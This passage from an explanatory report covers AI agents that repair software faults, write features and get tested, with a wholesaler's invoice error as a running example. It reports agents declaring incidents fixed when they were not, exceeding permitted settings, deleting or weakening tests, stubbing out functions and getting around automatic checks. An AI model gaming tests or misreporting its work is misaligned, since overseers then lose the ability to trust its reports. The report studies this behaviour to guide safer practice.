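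Invoices already sent stay wrong after the switch. If the fault ran for five days, there are 2,000 wrong invoices and $30,000 in overcharges. The maintenance system can find these invoices by using the old code to reprice every order since the flag was turned on and comparing each result with the invoice. For each overcharge, the company owes the customer a credit note (a document that reduces an earlier bill), or a refund if the customer has already paid. The company also needs to correct the wrong amounts in the ledger and any tax calculated from them.

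These corrections also change records, and a mistake in them could affect more customers than the original fault. The software shouldn't overwrite the old invoices, because customers have copies and the accounts must show what the company actually billed. A careful procedure would be to prepare all 2,000 credit notes, have a person check a sample against the contracts, and only then send them.

Turning off the flag and issuing credit notes leaves the faulty code in place. If nobody records why the flag is off, another team may turn it back on. The incident should stay open until corrected code passes the metamorphic check and the last credit note has been sent.

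### Checking that the fault has gone

Many agents fail at the last step of an investigation, even with the right fix in place. The most detailed evidence comes from Incident-Arena, a benchmark by Fu and colleagues with 20 tasks on three live applications. Thirteen tasks use a workplace chat system, six use ERPNext, an open-source resource-planning system, and one uses an online shop. An agent has one hour to find and repair the fault. After it declares the incident over, automatic checks measure errors and response times for three minutes under continuing traffic. Depending on the task, the checks also restart the repaired service or repeat the event that triggered the fault. Finally, they confirm that protected data is intact and that the agent changed only what the task allowed.

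The researchers ran ten models at every available reasoning-effort setting, three times per task, for 3,000 runs in total. The best configuration, GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest setting, passed 64.3% of its runs according to the paper's abstract. The conclusion gives 65% and a chart of results by task gives 60%, so the exact figure is uncertain.

Agents struggled more with other parts of the task than with finding the remedy. They took their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes. In 1,638 runs (55% of those with a usable record), the agent carried out every action in the reference solution, but only 966 of these runs (59%) passed.

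In 340 of the 672 runs that applied the whole fix and still failed, the only problem was that service had not recovered. Some agents declared success while a restart was still in progress or a queue was still emptying. More often, the agent hadn't cleaned up damage left by the fault, such as duplicate records or a backlog. The wholesaler's 2,000 wrong invoices are damage of this kind.

Another 329 of these runs failed a safety check, often because the agent kept making changes after the fix. In 38 of them, the agent corrected the number of connections to a database and then raised it above the permitted maximum. When agents changed nothing after the full fix, 69.6% of runs passed, compared with 53% when they made further changes.

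Agents that declared success within two minutes of their last correct action passed 71.7% of the time, compared with 18.6% for those that took ten minutes or more. An agent that sees the service still failing will naturally keep working, so a long delay may be a sign of trouble rather than its cause, and stopping sooner would not necessarily help. Fu and colleagues found the same pattern within individual tasks, so it isn't just that hard tasks take longer, but the slower runs may already have gone wrong. They recommend checking the service under load and leaving a working fix alone.

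Many repairs were also temporary. In 782 of the 1,948 failures, the agent's change was in place when it declared success but didn't survive a restart or the next trigger. This can happen when an agent changes a setting in a running program but not in the file that the program reads when it starts. In tasks with more than one fault, agents often fixed only part of the problem. Of 595 partial repairs, they declared 549 complete, and 15 passed.

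Agents applied the whole fix in 71% of runs on the resource-planning system and 45% on the chat system, but passed 38% of runs on each. GPT-6 Astra applied the whole fix in 98% of its resource-planning runs and passed 68%. All six of these tasks had two faults in database or queue settings, such as a missing permission and too little memory, and none involved a wrong calculation.

More reasoning helped only a little. For the eight models with five effort settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the average cost of a run rose from $1.46 to $3.38. Because there were only 20 tasks, the true effect on the pass rate could be anything from a loss of about 5 percentage points to a gain of about 14.

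A quick check can wrongly suggest that a fault is fixed. In a further experiment, Fu and colleagues altered one task so that an outside process reintroduced the fault about once a second, which made a lasting repair impossible. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had resolved the fault. Each time, it had tried writing to the database and happened to succeed before the fault returned.

The wholesaler therefore needs to decide how long to watch orders after switching off the flag. About 17 split orders arrive in an hour. If switching off the flag had fixed only nine in ten of them, there would still be about a 17% chance (0.9 to the power of 17) that the next 17 were all correct. The chance of 44 correct orders in a row would be about 1%, so watching for just under three hours gives much better evidence that the fix worked. The checks should compare invoices with contracts or order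 confirmations.

### Why benchmark scores differ

Published scores for this work range from a few percent to 100%, largely because the tests measure different things.

| Benchmark | What the agents faced | Models tested | What counted as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SREGym, by Clark and colleagues | 90 problems in live systems, one incident at a time | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.5 | A correct diagnosis and a healthy system | 60.7% |
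| R2Act, by Qi and colleagues | 302 recorded incidents | Five, including DeepSeek and Qwen models | A valid action on a valid target | 60.3% |
| DBA-Bench, by Chen and colleagues | 106 problems in live databases | Several, including GPT-5.5 | A safe recovery | 17.9% |
| SRE-Marathon, by Tian and colleagues | About 60 overlapping faults in an hour | Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.6 Luna | Partial credit for each stage | 41.3 out of 100 |
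| Incident-Arena, by Fu and colleagues | 20 tasks in live systems | Ten, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | A recovery that lasts, within permitted changes | 64.3% |

In Clark and colleagues' tests, Claude Code had the highest rate of correct diagnosis, at 72.6%, and Stratus had the highest rate of restoring service, at 78.5%. No agent did both in more than 60.7% of runs. A language model graded the diagnoses with a nine-question checklist, and its grades matched a human expert's in 95 of 100 sampled cases.

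The scores also depended on how familiar the problems were. In runs without disturbances, Claude Code succeeded at both steps 60.8% of the time on problems taken from older benchmarks, but 28.2% of the time on 13 problems of new kinds, including hardware faults and metastable failures. Thirteen problems is a small sample, but the scores of the two other agents with strong models fell even further.

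SRE-Marathon tests agents on overlapping faults, with about six active at a time. Each fault lasts 4 to 12 minutes before the benchmark removes it. The benchmark starts the agent every two minutes and stops it after 110 seconds, but the agent can leave notes for its next turn. For each fault, the agent earns a third of the credit if it links the right alerts to an incident, another third if it then finds the cause, and the last third if it then repairs the fault in time. An agent that linked every alert correctly and did nothing else would score 33 out of 100.

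The system with the best score, 41.3, repaired only 1.7% of faults, so the score is a poor measure of repair. That system groups alerts by fixed rules and calls a language model once per turn. The highest repair rate, 2.4%, came from a program of prepared rules with no language model. The models tested were fairly cheap, at less than $8 per run, so the results don't show what the strongest models could do.

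Lack of time hurt the agents. In one case, a release referred to a nonexistent version of a program, and the remedy was a rollback. Claude Code identified the affected program but tried three other changes first. It reached the rollback two minutes before the benchmark removed the fault, too late for the rollback to take effect. One simple agent fully handled 16.7% of faults in runs with five faults, 6.7% in runs with ten, and none in the full test. The shorter runs also differed in other ways, so the number of faults may not explain the whole difference.

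Tian and colleagues also compared each agent with doing nothing. Four agents using Kimi K2.5 left users with 24% to 51% more failed or slow requests than if nobody had acted. When the same four used GPT-5.6 Luna, users had fewer of these requests than if nobody had acted. A company could make a similar comparison by recording how often service recovers before its maintenance system does anything.

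Vendors report much better results. Rachleff and colleagues say that Devin Oncall scored 100% on SREGym-Lite, a smaller set of problems from SREGym, with either GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Cognition ran this evaluation itself. The claim is plausible because, by Cognition's account, the public leaderboard also shows 100% for a competitor, CloudThinker. But the set has only 17 faults (Fu and colleagues list 21). With one attempt per fault, a system with a true success rate of 84% would get all 17 right about one time in 20. GPT-6 Astra scored much lower on Incident-Arena, probably because the checks there are stricter, although it also ran in a different agent.

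Cognition's customer results are harder to assess. The company says its agent handled 50% of incidents from start to finish at AngelList, an investment platform, and found the right root cause 3.5 times as often as AngelList's own tool. Without the number and severity of the incidents, a new customer can't predict its own results from either figure. At RV Tech, a joint venture of Rivian and Volkswagen, the agent gathers logs and sorts reports, and engineers review its analysis. This arrangement is roughly autonomy level 1. At Reducto, it often fixes medium-severity problems, or writes and tests a code change before it calls an engineer.

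Most of these tests would also have missed the wholesaler's problem, because they measure recovery mainly by failed requests, response times and the state of programs. Before buying such a product, the wholesaler could recreate past incidents on a test copy of its system, including a few that produced wrong records without an error, and count how many stay fixed after a restart.

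## Writing the repair or the new feature

Switching off the flag stopped the wholesaler's overcharging, but the faulty discount code is still in the software and needs correcting. Before language models existed, programs could write simple corrections by trying many small changes and keeping those that passed the tests.

### Repair by trial and error

Researchers call the field automated program repair. One of its best-known early systems was GenProg, which a group at the University of Virginia and the University of New Mexico presented in 2009. GenProg requires a set of tests, at least one of which fails because of the fault. It runs the tests and records which statements each one executes. Statements that run only in failing tests are the most suspicious. GenProg then makes many variants of the program by deleting suspicious statements or inserting statements from elsewhere in the program.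 It keeps the variants that pass the most tests, alters and combines them, and repeats the process until one passes every test.

GenProg can't write a statement that the program doesn't already contain. This matters less if the code for a fix usually exists somewhere in the same codebase. *Catching Developers in the Flow* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) calls this idea the plastic surgery hypothesis. The hypothesis holds at the wholesaler, where the old code that compares the whole order with the $250 limit is still behind the flag. But GenProg's search could also delete the limit. If the only failing test is a $300 split order, that change would pass too, and every small order would then get a discount.

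Facebook began testing a more elaborate system, SapFix, in 2018. It generated fixes for crashes that another tool, Sapienz, found in the company's Android apps. According to The Register (2018), SapFix could undo all or part of the change that introduced the bug, or apply a template drawn from engineers' past fixes. If neither worked, it made small changes to the statement that caused the crash.

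In its first three months, SapFix built 165 candidate patches for 57 crashes, about half from templates and half by altering code. *Automated Program Repair Deployed at Facebook*, a summary of the developers' own paper, reports that 131 passed all tests and that SapFix made 55 suggestions to engineers. Facebook's *Finding and fixing software bugs automatically with SapFix and Sapienz* adds that engineers accepted and released some patches, and that a person had to confirm each one. Marginean, Bader and colleagues (2019) observed in *SapFix* that developers may prefer to copy a proposed fix and make it their own.

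When the fault is a crash, a failed patch is easy to detect because the software still crashes. Checking a patch for the discount fault requires a test that includes the correct amount.

### How an agent writes a repair

An agent reads the program and writes new code for it. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) describes such an agent at Meta, and Ziftci and colleagues describe one at Google called FlowAgent. Both agents start from a test that already fails. The discount fault has no such test, so the wholesaler's agent has to write one first.

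The test uses the $300 order that ships in parts of $180 and $120, and checks that the discount is $15. The agent must take that amount from the contract. If it got the amount by running the current code, the test would check for $0 and pass despite the error. The agent then runs the test with the flag on, when it should fail, and with the flag off, when it should pass. If it fails both times, the test itself is probably wrong.

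Next, the agent reads the code. Ten of the 15 tools available to Meta's agent only open or search files. The agent also receives the change that a rule-based program has identified as the likely cause. At the wholesaler, the agent should look for every other place that uses the discount calculation, because quotes and credit notes may depend on it.

The usual format for describing a code change includes line numbers, and Maddila and colleagues found that models invented them. The models did better when they wrote out the old text and the new text that should replace it.

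The agent runs the tests after each edit and revises the code if any fail. Suppose its first edit compares the shipments' total with $250 but still calculates the 5% discount separately for each shipment, rounding each result to the nearest cent. The $300 test passes. But an order shipped in two parts of $150.10 gets two discounts of $7.51, or $15.02 in total, while the same order in one shipment gets $15.01. The metamorphic check on splitting fails because of the extra cent, and the agent changes the code to calculate the discount once, on the order total.

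Feedback from test results and static analysis, which examines code without running it, seems to matter a great deal. On 123 past test failures at Meta, the agent solved 28.5% without either kind of feedback. With both, it solved 42.3%, after an average of about 12 rounds of feedback. Allowing several attempts at each failure raised the best result to 61%.

When the tests pass, the agent submits a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can inspect before merging it into the main code. FlowAgent first confirms that the tests ran in the last round, and runs them again if they didn't, because a model may wrongly report success. FlowAgent stops after 100 tool calls or 30 minutes. At Meta, a second language model checks the patch against the company's standards before an engineer reads it.

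The wholesaler's pull request should include the new test, a short explanation of the cause, and the result of repricing a day's orders with the corrected code. All 400 split orders should match their order confirmations, and the other 19,600 should cost the same as before. The person who approves the change can check those two results first.

### Correcting the invoices already sent

The agent also has to write a separate program to issue credit notes for the 2,000 wrong invoices. This program will run only once, so people won't be able to spot a mistake in one run and fix it before the next.

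The program could easily credit customers twice. If it loses its connection after issuing 1,200 credit notes and somebody restarts it, a carelessly written version will start again at the first invoice and issue another $18,000 in credits. The program can avoid this by recording each credit note against its invoice number and skipping any invoice that already has one. It must also check for credits that staff issued by hand, since about ten overcharged customers will have complained during the five days of the fault.

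Before the program sends anything, its list of credit notes should total $30,000 minus whatever staff have already credited. Whoever is responsible for the accounts should approve this list separately from the code, because the list can be wrong even if the repair is correct.

### How many repairs engineers accept

Meta and Google have each published the share of their agents' repairs that engineers used. Meta's figures cover three months, and Google's cover 295,508 suggestions since October 2025.

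| | Engineers opened or reviewed | Accepted, of those opened or reviewed | Accepted, of all offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's agent | 80% | 31.5% | 25.5% |
| Google's FlowAgent | 22% | 43.9% | 9.7% |

Google's low overall share is partly due to timing. Meta's agent works on tests that fail after a change has gone into the main code, and Meta sends each repair to a particular engineer. Google's FlowAgent works on changes that a developer hasn't finished, so its fix has to arrive before the developer moves on. FlowAgent takes a median of about 10 minutes to find a fix, and the developer takes a median of 27 minutes to make the next edit. Google still discarded 126,310 finished fixes because the developer had already moved on.

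Both companies also chose which failures to try to fix. FlowAgent skipped about 70% of the changes with failing tests, including very large changes and those that other programs had written. It found a fix that passed the tests for 54% of the rest.

A fix that passes the tests isn't always right. Three experienced developers judged 67% of FlowAgent's fixes correct in a random sample of 195 failures, though they didn't own the code. Among the fixes that developers opened and rejected, one switched off the failing test, another hid the failure inside an error handler, and a third replaced an exact count with "greater than 2". The acceptance rate understates how useful the suggestions were, because some developers understood a correct fix from the preview and then typed it in themselves. Marginean and colleagues had noticed similar behavior at Facebook.

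FlowAgent's instructions also allow it to change a test's expected result. That makes sense when a developer has deliberately changed the program's behaviour and the test is out of date. At the wholesaler it would be dangerous, because an agent could make the $300 test pass by changing the expected $15 to $0. An agent that repairs production faults shouldn't be free to edit the expected amounts.

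Agents also seem to repair bugs more successfully when machines report them. In *Evaluating Agent based Program Repair at Google*, an earlier agent produced at least one patch equivalent to the engineers' own for 42% of machine-reported bugs, but for only 13.4% of those reported by people. Machine reports probably contain more exact evidence. A failing test, for example, gives the agent much more information than a customer's complaint that "the discount looks wrong." The two groups of bugs may also differ in difficulty.

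Language models are better at repairing simpler faults. *Auto-repair without test cases* (2025) tested them on about 1,000 builds of industrial software that had failed because the code didn't compile, meaning the computer couldn't translate it into a runnable program. The models got up to 63% of them to build. Two developers judged 83% of a sample of those fixes reasonable or better, which suggests a usable repair for roughly half the failures.

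Acceptance rates from public software projects are higher but harder to interpret. According to *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), projects have merged 53% to 69% of agents' performance fixes each month since May 2025. But the person running the agent merged most of the accepted fixes from Codex, Cursor or Claude Code. Of 306 such fixes, 209 were merged within an hour, and 97% of those have no written comment from a person. A high acceptance rate may therefore show only that nobody reviewed the fixes.

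### Elastic's broken builds and the Bun port

Agents do best when something outside them already defines the right result. Elastic's *CI/CD pipelines with agentic AI* describes a small example. Elastic sells search and monitoring software, and one of its codebases uses about 500 outside libraries. A conventional program opens a pull request whenever a library has a new version, and some of these updates break the build. An agent then reads the error log, edits Elastic's code to suit the new version, and repeats the steps that failed. When it submits a fix, the whole build runs again, so Elastic doesn't have to rely on the agent's report of success.

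In its first month, with 45% of the libraries included, the agent repaired 24 pull requests. Elastic estimates that this saved 20 days of work, or most of a day per repair, but doesn't report how many attempts failed. The agent repeatedly fixed the build by removing the update, until the team told it never to lower a version number. Elastic also switches off automatic merging whenever the agent has contributed, so a person always reviews the result, which makes this autonomy level 2.

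Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, is a much larger case. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he used agents to translate 535,496 lines of code into the programming language Rust in 11 days. He created Bun and works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model he used, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. His account is detailed, but it's also good publicity for his employer.

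Sumner spent about three hours with the model writing a guide to the translation, tried it on three files, and then ran up to 64 agents in parallel on all 1,448 files. For each piece of code, one agent wrote the translation and two others looked for mistakes. The reviewers saw the change but not the writer's reasoning, and Sumner told them to assume the code was wrong. When he asked for everything to compile, some agents replaced difficult functions with empty stand-ins. He then told the reviewers to reject workarounds that needed long explanations, and the problem stopped.

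Sumner could trust the result as much as he did because Bun's tests are written in a third language and run equally well against the old and new versions. On Linux, about 60,000 tests make almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the port only after all the tests had passed on every platform and he had checked that the agents hadn't skipped or deleted any. The model usage would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. He estimated that the same work would have taken three engineers a year.

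The port still introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one, a safety check also performed a necessary step, which was lost because the new language leaves such checks out of the released version. In another, an agent had left a temporary value in place, which reduced the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, too few for some real projects. But Sumner also counts 128 bugs in the old version that the new one fixes.

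### Why a new feature is harder to judge

The Bun port involved about a million lines of new code, but it was easier to judge than the wholesaler's monthly invoice in one respect, because the old Bun defined the right behaviour. The wholesaler has never issued a monthly invoice, so there is no earlier version to check the new code against. The code can follow the request exactly and still produce a bill that the customer or the finance department rejects.

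Suppose a customer's contract gives 5% off orders over $250, and the customer places ten $100 orders in a month. The discount is zero if the threshold applies to each order, but $50 if it applies to the month's total. An agent that doesn't ask which interpretation is right will pick one itself.

A person therefore has to settle some questions between the request and the finished feature, and an agent can do most of the remaining work.

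| Stage | What the agent can draft | What a person must settle |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Questions that the request leaves open | Which customers can have monthly invoices |
| Acceptance criteria | Worked examples with amounts | Whether the discount limit applies per order or per month, and when payment is due |
| Design | The programs and records that would change, with alternatives | Whether to accept anything hard to reverse, such as a new format for old records |
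| Code and tests | All of it | Any case the agent finds that the criteria don't cover |
| Documentation | Instructions for staff and customers, and a record of the decisions | Whether the text agrees with the contracts |

Acceptance criteria are the conditions that finished work must meet. They work best as examples with real amounts, such as "ten $100 orders in May produce one invoice for $1,000, dated 1 June, with no discount". A sales manager who can't read code can say at once whether the example is right, and the agent can turn it into a test. More examples should cover the awkward cases, such as an order placed in May that ships in June, goods returned after the invoice is sent, and a customer who changes to monthly billing mid-month.

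Some of these questions are business questions, even though they look technical. For example, if customers have 30 days to pay from the invoice date, switching to monthly billing would make payment for a 1 May order due about a month later. The finance department should decide whether the company can afford to wait.

An agent can help find such questions, but it won't find all of them. In *LLM-assisted web application functional requirements generation*, Gupta, Gupta and colleagues (2025) asked four language models to write the requirements for a dining-hall management system. The results were mostly correct and unambiguous, but some were inconsistent, and the models differed significantly in how much they left out. The researchers could measure the gaps because they had a reference specification. A company with a new feature has no such reference, and missing rules are much harder to notice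 than wrong ones.

The answer to the discount question also affects how well anyone can test the feature. If the limit applies to each order, the monthly invoice should equal the sum of the separate invoices the company would have sent before, apart from rounding. The maintenance system can check this on a year of past orders. If the limit applies to the month's total, that comparison doesn't work for discounts, and the company must rely more on its worked examples. Either way, customers who keep their separate invoices should see no change, which the system can also check.

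The evidence that agents do worse on features than on repairs is less clear than this reasoning suggests. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) found that projects accepted agents' pull requests less often than people's, with particularly large gaps for bug fixes as well as for new features and performance work. The study is from mid-2025, and agents have improved a lot since then.

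### Features on workflow platforms

Many companies add features by building workflows, which are sequences of ready-made steps such as "request approval" and "notify the supplier". *Fine-Tune an SLM or Prompt an LLM?* (2025) describes a tool at ServiceNow, a large workflow platform, that generates a whole workflow from a written request. Its developers point out that building a workflow takes expert knowledge of the company's system, even though the editing screens are easy to use. They labelled about a thousand workflows from ten subject areas to evaluate the tool.

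*Evaluating LLM Trade-offs for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tests a similar tool from IBM and measures two kinds of success. A workflow succeeds structurally if it has the right format, passes validation and displays correctly. Another language model separately judges whether the workflow does what the user asked. For example, a workflow that sends every purchase over $250 for approval can succeed structurally even if the user wrote $2,500.

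Salesforce, whose platform stores companies' customer records, uses agents for both repairs and development. Salesforce's *Inside ApexGuru Agentic Code Fixing* (2025) presents a product that finds slow code in customers' own programs, then writes, validates and refines a correction. For its internal development, Salesforce says customer-facing incidents per merged pull request fell 47.1% between April 2025 and April 2026. But developers merged 79% more pull requests each, according to The Decoder's *Salesforce claims AI agents cut a 231-day migration to 13 days*, so incidents per developer fell by only about 5% (1.79 × 0.529 ≈ 0.95). This is a good result for so much more output if the pull requests are comparable in size. If agents split the same work into smaller pull requests, the rate per pull request would fall even with no improvement in quality.

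### Building without writing or reading the code

StrongDM, which sells software for controlling employees' access to systems, went further than any of these. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a team there whose rules forbid people to write or review code. McCarthy and two others founded the team in July 2025.

StrongDM's AI team soon found that ordinary tests weren't enough. An agent could pass a narrow test by writing a function that always returned "true", or rewrite the test to suit the code. So the team wrote scenarios, which describe what a user does from start to finish, and often kept them outside the codebase, where the agents writing the code couldn't see them. Willison (2026), who visited the team in October 2025, compares these hidden scenarios in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* to the data that researchers hold back when they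 train a model.

A language model judges each run through a scenario. The team uses "satisfaction" to mean the share of runs that would probably satisfy the user. The agents also built imitations of outside services, such as Slack and Google Drive, to run thousands of scenarios an hour. The wholesaler could build an imitation of its tax service or its bank to test failures that it couldn't safely cause in the real ones.

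An average score can hide a rare fault, though. If the wholesaler's scenarios had the same mix of orders as its real business, software with the discount fault would score 98%, because only 2% of orders are split. To expose the fault, the wholesaler would have to score split orders separately, and somebody would have to know that they mattered.

McCarthy gives no figures for defects or incidents, so his account shows that a team can work this way but not how reliable its software is. He suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on model usage, which Willison puts at $20,000 a month and considers hard to justify for many businesses. Willison was also surprised to see anyone build security software from code that nobody had read, and Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* argues that existing rules aren't ready for this practice.

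OpenAI used a similar approach to build a new internal product. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) reports that three engineers, later seven, produced about a million lines of code in five months without writing any by hand. They merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, and he estimates that the work took a tenth of the usual time. People set priorities, turned users' comments into acceptance criteria and checked the outcomes. They could review code but didn't have to, and agents did most of the review among themselves.

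Progress was slow at first because the agents lacked tools and information. The engineers gave each agent its own running copy of the product, with logs and measurements, so it could reproduce a fault and confirm a repair. They also put design decisions into files next to the code, because agents couldn't use what was only in a chat or in somebody's head. Lopopolo warns that the results depend on this preparation and may not carry over to other projects.

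His team lets most changes in with few checks, reasoning that mistakes are easy to correct and waiting does more harm. That reasoning doesn't hold for the wholesaler, where one mistake went on for five days and led to 2,000 credit notes, though it may hold for an internal product with a few hundred users.

### Costs that appear later

Agents copy the patterns they find in existing code, including bad ones. At OpenAI, the engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up the results. They later wrote down rules, such as preferring shared functions to new copies of the same logic. Agents now regularly look for violations and submit corrections, most of which a person can review in under a minute. Lopopolo says nobody yet knows whether such a codebase stays coherent over several years.

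Duplicated code causes trouble when only one copy changes. If an agent gives the monthly invoice its own discount calculation and the company later raises the limit from $250 to $300, somebody must remember to change both. But removing every duplicate can also do damage. An agent that merged the website's discount calculation with the invoicing software's would put the same mistake on the confirmation and the invoice, so the reconciliation would no longer catch it. The company should therefore mark the website's calculation as deliberately separate.

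Growing complexity is harder to notice. An agent can often repair a fault by adding a special case, such as one for split orders or returned goods. Ten independent conditions allow 1,024 (2^10) combinations, and no hand-written test suite will cover them all. OpenAI's team also sometimes had agents rewrite parts of public libraries instead of using the originals. This gave the team code its agents could inspect, but more code to maintain.

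Agents' changes may also need repair more often than people's. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 4,505 merged pull requests from agents and found that 4.5% needed a confirmed fix within 30 days. Over a shared period in the same projects, the rate was 3.7% for agents and 2.3% for people. The gap may partly reflect the kinds of work people gave to agents, and a 30-day window can miss faults like the wholesaler's, which can go unnoticed for longer.

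Finally, the company may end up with code that no employee understands. OpenAI's figures come to about 670 lines per pull request and more than 2,000 lines per engineer per day, which is more than most people could read carefully. This was less of a problem for Sumner's team because the new Bun closely follows the structure of the old one. Anyone who knew the old code can find their way around the new version, but a new feature has no earlier version to help people understand it.

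This matters most when the agent can't repair a fault and staff have to take over. To check whether they can, the wholesaler could have an engineer repair a planted discount fault on a test copy every few months without the agent's help. If that takes two days, a similar failure in production could mean 800 wrong invoices before anyone corrects the code, unless a flag or a rollback stops them first.

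## Testing a change that the system wrote

The wholesaler's agent now has a corrected version of the discount code and a test that passes. Before releasing the code, the company needs evidence that it's right for every order. Passing tests are only partial evidence because they cover a limited number of cases. They are even weaker evidence when the same system wrote both the code and the tests, since a misunderstanding in one is likely to appear in the other.

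### Plausible patches and correct ones

Researchers call a patch plausible if it passes the tests used to check it, and correct if it makes the software do what it is supposed to do. A patch that took $15 off every split order would be plausible because it would pass the wholesaler's $300 test, but it would be incorrect because it would also take $15 off a $40 order.

Most evidence on how often a patch passes its tests without being correct comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent writes a patch from a description of a problem, and the benchmark runs tests on the result. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) studied three agents' passing patches on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people had screened for quality. When the researchers ran each project's full test suite, 7.8%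 of these patches failed. The benchmark had run only the test files that the developers changed in their own fix, so it missed failures in the other test files.

The full test suites missed some wrong patches too. The researchers built a tool, PatchDiff, that uses a language model to write tests that pass on either the agent's patch or the developers' patch, but not both. It found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the plausible patches. The researchers examined 77 of these by hand and judged 22 certainly wrong and four correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51. From this they estimated that about 11% of plausible patches were wrong, though the true share would be higher if some of the undecided ones were also wrong.

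Half of the 22 wrong patches fixed the reported problem but broke something else. In one task, a geometry program rejected ordinary points when a certain setting was off, because it wrongly treated their coordinates as imaginary numbers. The agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates with the setting off, so the program then accepted points that did have them.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used language models to write harder tests for the same 500 tasks. They ran these on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the 30 top-ranked agents. The new tests rejected 19.8% of the patches, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one task, the original test used only text passwords, and 25 patches that passed it failed when the password was a number. Because language models wrote the new tests, some of the rejected patches may have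 been correct, although the researchers tried to loosen any test that ruled out a valid alternative.

An older analysis cited in *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) found that 12.75% of 251 patches from an agent using GPT-4 were wrong but passed the tests. The estimates range from about 8% to 20%, partly because some researchers checked the patches more thoroughly than others. All cover agents from 2025 or earlier, and newer agents may do better.

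Maintainers may also reject a correct patch for reasons that tests don't measure, for example because it ignores the project's conventions or will be hard to change later.

### When one system writes the code and the tests

A language model that has just written faulty code tends to write tests that the code passes. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models write solutions to short Python problems. For each problem, they kept the faulty solution whose fault was hardest to detect. Tests that a model wrote before the code caught 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests it wrote after the faulty code. Telling the model to reason step by step made no difference.

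The models were mostly small and cheap, and the problems were short, so the figures for a large system could be quite different. But the cause probably isn't specific to small models. A model's output depends on all the text before it, and faulty code in that text suggests that the faulty behaviour is intended. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) describes the same effect. When models wrote tests from faulty code, only about 3% of the tests failed on that code and passed on the fixed version.

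The wholesaler can reduce this effect by having a separate agent write the tests from the customers' contracts, without access to the discount code. But even the tests that came first in Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment missed three-quarters of the faults, so the wholesaler also needs other checks.

Letting an agent edit existing tests creates a different problem. Lee (2026), in *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair*, studied a prototype that explored the screens of a large business application, wrote tests for them and repaired tests that failed. Lee analysed 300 reports from 126 days of operation, covering ten groups of tests. In seven groups, the prototype got every remaining test to pass.

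Two of those seven successes were false. In one group, the prototype replaced a check that a value was exactly 5 with a check that accepted any non-zero number. In the other, it deleted a test after several failed attempts to repair it, and the final report then showed a 100% pass rate. Both cases show how an agent can raise its pass rate by making the tests worse. Excluding these two groups lowers the success rate from 70% to 50%. There were only ten groups, and one person classified all the results, so neither percentage is strong evidence about other systems.

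Agents sometimes pass a check without doing the task. They got around the automatic check in 10.2% of attempts on SWE-Marathon, a coding benchmark that Fu and colleagues cite.

### How much a second check helps

Suppose a maintenance system writes 1,000 changes, of which 700 are correct. If 98% of the correct changes and 20% of the wrong ones pass the tests, then 686 correct changes and 60 wrong ones pass. The chance that a passing change is wrong is therefore 60 in 746, or about 8%.

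The company then adds a second check that accepts every correct change. This check might pass 30% of the remaining wrong changes if it has nothing in common with the tests, but 90% if it is based on the same misunderstanding as the tests.

| | Correct changes that pass | Wrong changes that pass | Share of passing changes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | 686 | 60 | 8.0% |
| Tests and an independent check | 686 | 18 | 2.6% |
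| Tests and a check that shares their misunderstanding | 686 | 54 | 7.3% |

If the wholesaler released ten passing changes a week, it would release a wrong one almost every week with the tests alone, and about one a month with the independent check. The check based on the same misunderstanding costs just as much to run but prevents only one in ten wrong releases.

Repeated attempts let more wrong changes pass the tests. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 tasks are too hard for the agent, so every change it writes for them is wrong. If the agent can try five different changes per task, and each has a 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). About 202 wrong changes would then pass, along with nearly all 700 correct ones, so 22% of the passing changes would be wrong. A company should therefore limit the number of attempts and record how many each change needed. Lee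 suggests stopping after six or seven and passing the problem to a person.

### Six checks

The table lists six checks, ordered roughly by how much effort they take. The first two suit every change. The others are most worthwhile for class 2 and class 3 changes, where a mistake is harder to undo.

| Check | What it catches | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Regression tests that the system can't edit | Damage to features that used to work | Machine time, and false failures to investigate |
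| Hidden acceptance scenarios | Code that fits the visible tests but not the user's needs | Time from people who know the business |
| Property-based tests | Unusual inputs that nobody thought of | Working out which properties must hold |
| Mutation testing | Gaps in the tests themselves | Many runs of the test suite |
| Replay of recorded traffic | Unintended changes for existing customers | A realistic copy of the system and its data |
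| Formal proof | Any departure from the specification, for all inputs | Specialist work, repeated when the code changes |

A regression test checks that something that used to work still works. The wholesaler should keep these tests where the maintenance system can read them but not edit them, and the release process should always run this protected copy. It should run the whole suite, because the 7.8% of patches that Wang and colleagues caught had passed the test files that the benchmark selected. It should also compare the number of tests run with the number in the previous run to detect deleted or skipped tests.

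Some tests have to change when the business changes. If the company raises the discount limit from $250 to $300, a few of the amounts the tests expect will be out of date. The maintenance system can propose new amounts, but altering its own tests is a class 3 change, so someone responsible for pricing should approve the new amounts separately from the code. Lee similarly recommends human approval for any change that alters what a test checks or reduces the number of tests.

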